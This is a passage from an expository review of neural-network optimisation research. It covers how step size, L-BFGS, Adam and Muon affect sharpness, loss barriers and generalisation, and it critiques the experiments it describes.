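Galli and colleagues tested an extreme version of the idea, a method that doubles or halves the step size at every step until the loss is about as high as a moving reference value allows. They trained with the full batch on 5,000 images from each of several datasets, mostly with the squared loss. For C classes, the sharpness can't go below 2/C, because the constants added to the C outputs always contribute that much curvature. Some runs quickly reached this lower limit and then stayed there for many iterations without learning, apparently at saddle points. Runs through slightly sharper valleys trained well and reached better test accuracy.

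The remedy was to keep the step size below C. Training with step size C is stable only up to a sharpness of 2/C, so smaller steps let the network stay in somewhat sharper regions. The flattest part of the loss surface was useless, so it is hard to argue that larger steps help simply by reducing curvature.

Step size also affects which examples a network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies, one continuing with step size η and the other with η/2. They then tracked the training loss on four groups of 50 images and compared the copies at equal values of step size times number of steps.

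The larger step size reduced the loss faster on images pushed far from the average of their class and on images with deliberately wrong labels. The smaller step size reduced it faster on typical images and on ambiguous ones near the boundary between the classes. The proposed explanation is that swings along the steepest direction mostly help examples whose gradients point that way. Most of the advantage disappeared when the unusual images were pushed in random directions instead of a shared one. The pattern also weakened as the number of classes grew. Fitting wrong labels faster is hardly a benefit, so the effect of a large step size can't be a general preference for simpler functions.

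### A method that uses curvature

Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so it takes long steps where the surface is flat and short ones where it is steep. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from recent gradients, because calculating the whole Hessian takes too much computation. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, run on the full batch with a search for the best step length.

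They trained four small networks on 50,000 MNIST images: a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 50 units, a LeNet, a recurrent network that reads each image in 28 pieces, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. For each network and method, they started from 75 random points and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. They saved each run's weights at its lowest training loss and at its lowest test loss.

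L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD in all four networks. The best test losses were similar, but with further training the test loss of the L-BFGS networks rose sharply in every case except the autoencoder, a sign of overfitting. Yu and Morozov report only test loss, which can rise without any change in test accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that L-BFGS classifies fewer images correctly.

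To measure barriers, Yu and Morozov joined 300 random pairs of solutions from each set with a curve made of a straight line plus ten waves. They adjusted the waves to lower the loss along the curve, then recorded the highest loss that remained. The barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between L-BFGS solutions, again except for the autoencoder. They conclude that SGD ends in broad, connected valleys and L-BFGS in deeper, more isolated minima.

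Part of the difference may come from the scale of the weights. In the fully connected network, the weights found by L-BFGS had a standard deviation of 0.234, against 0.139 for SGD. With three layers and no biases, that alone would make the scores about 4.8 times larger, and the loss on any image misclassified along the path would grow in about the same proportion. The two methods also differ in both noise and their use of curvature, and the comparison did not include full-batch gradient descent, which would have helped separate these two effects.

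The networks are also not overparametrised, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them. The fully connected one has 42,200 weights for 50,000 images, so K − N is negative and doesn't guarantee any flat directions, and isolated minima would be less surprising than in a large network. The comparison is decent evidence that different optimisers end in different places on the same surface, but it is little evidence about overparametrised networks.

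### Adam and Muon

In older image experiments, networks trained with Adam often generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, attributed this to gradient noise. They found that the noise has heavy tails, so very large jumps are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Such jumps can carry the weights out of a narrow basin even if its walls are high. Adam weakens this effect by averaging past gradients and rescaling them, so in their theory SGD leaves sharp basins sooner.

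The theory assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction inside a basin, but an overparametrised network's basins have flat floors. The gap it explains also doesn't always appear. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD and Adam both reached 92% accuracy, and Muon 94%, with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each optimiser was tuned separately, and the learning rate fell steadily during training.

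| Optimiser | Adaptive sharpness, fixed learning rate | Adaptive sharpness, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

With the falling learning rate, Muon reached the sharpest solutions of the three optimisers and had the best accuracy, and sharpness didn't track the generalisation gap even among runs of the same optimiser. With a fixed learning rate, sharpness correlated with the gap among runs of the same optimiser (0.45 to 0.69), but not between optimisers. Čović and colleagues also found that Muon trains stably far above the sharpness limit that applies to Adam, after adjusting for how each optimiser rescales its steps. Nobody yet knows what limits Muon's sharpness, so it can't be predicted from the edge-of-stability argument.

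*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a clearer reason why optimisers can reach different functions. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so a pattern takes a time proportional to √s. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long.

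To test the consequences, they built a network in which seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output share one hidden layer. Each kind of input encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is always the same mapping from those numbers to four vectors. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 input-output combinations, which SGD and simplified Muon both fitted perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the unseen combinations, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires. The network trained with simplified Muon had a much higher rank and failed on the unseen combinations.

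This is direct evidence that the landscape alone does not explain generalisation, since the data, the architecture and the final training loss were the same. However, the experiment tests more than the usual kind of generalisation, because the unseen combinations came from a different distribution than the training data.

SGD's bias towards strong patterns can also hurt generalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST training image whose position revealed the digit, and tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than those trained with Muon. When it was bright, the SGD networks learned to use the pixel first and did worse.

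Other matrix-based optimisers needn't share Muon's bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. Shampoo, which like Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix, gave a lower-rank hidden layer than SGD or AdamW and forgot less of the earlier tasks. In the seven-input experiment, by contrast, the matrix-based method had the higher rank. The two tasks are very different, so rank alone is an unreliable summary of an optimiser's bias.

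Large language models show much smaller differences between optimisers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 124 million weights using six optimisers, including Adam and Muon but not plain SGD, from the same starting weights and on the same text. The final weights differed greatly, but after 2,000 steps the pattern of losses across 20,480 batches of unseen text was nearly the same for all six, apart from a constant shift. A better optimiser lowered the loss on easy and hard batches by about the same amount, whereas training on text from a different source could change the pattern.

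One possible reason is that pretraining keeps adding new text, so few solutions can agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. The choice of optimiser would then matter most when a network can fit a limited set of examples in many ways, which is also when the generalisation of overparametrised networks is hardest to explain.
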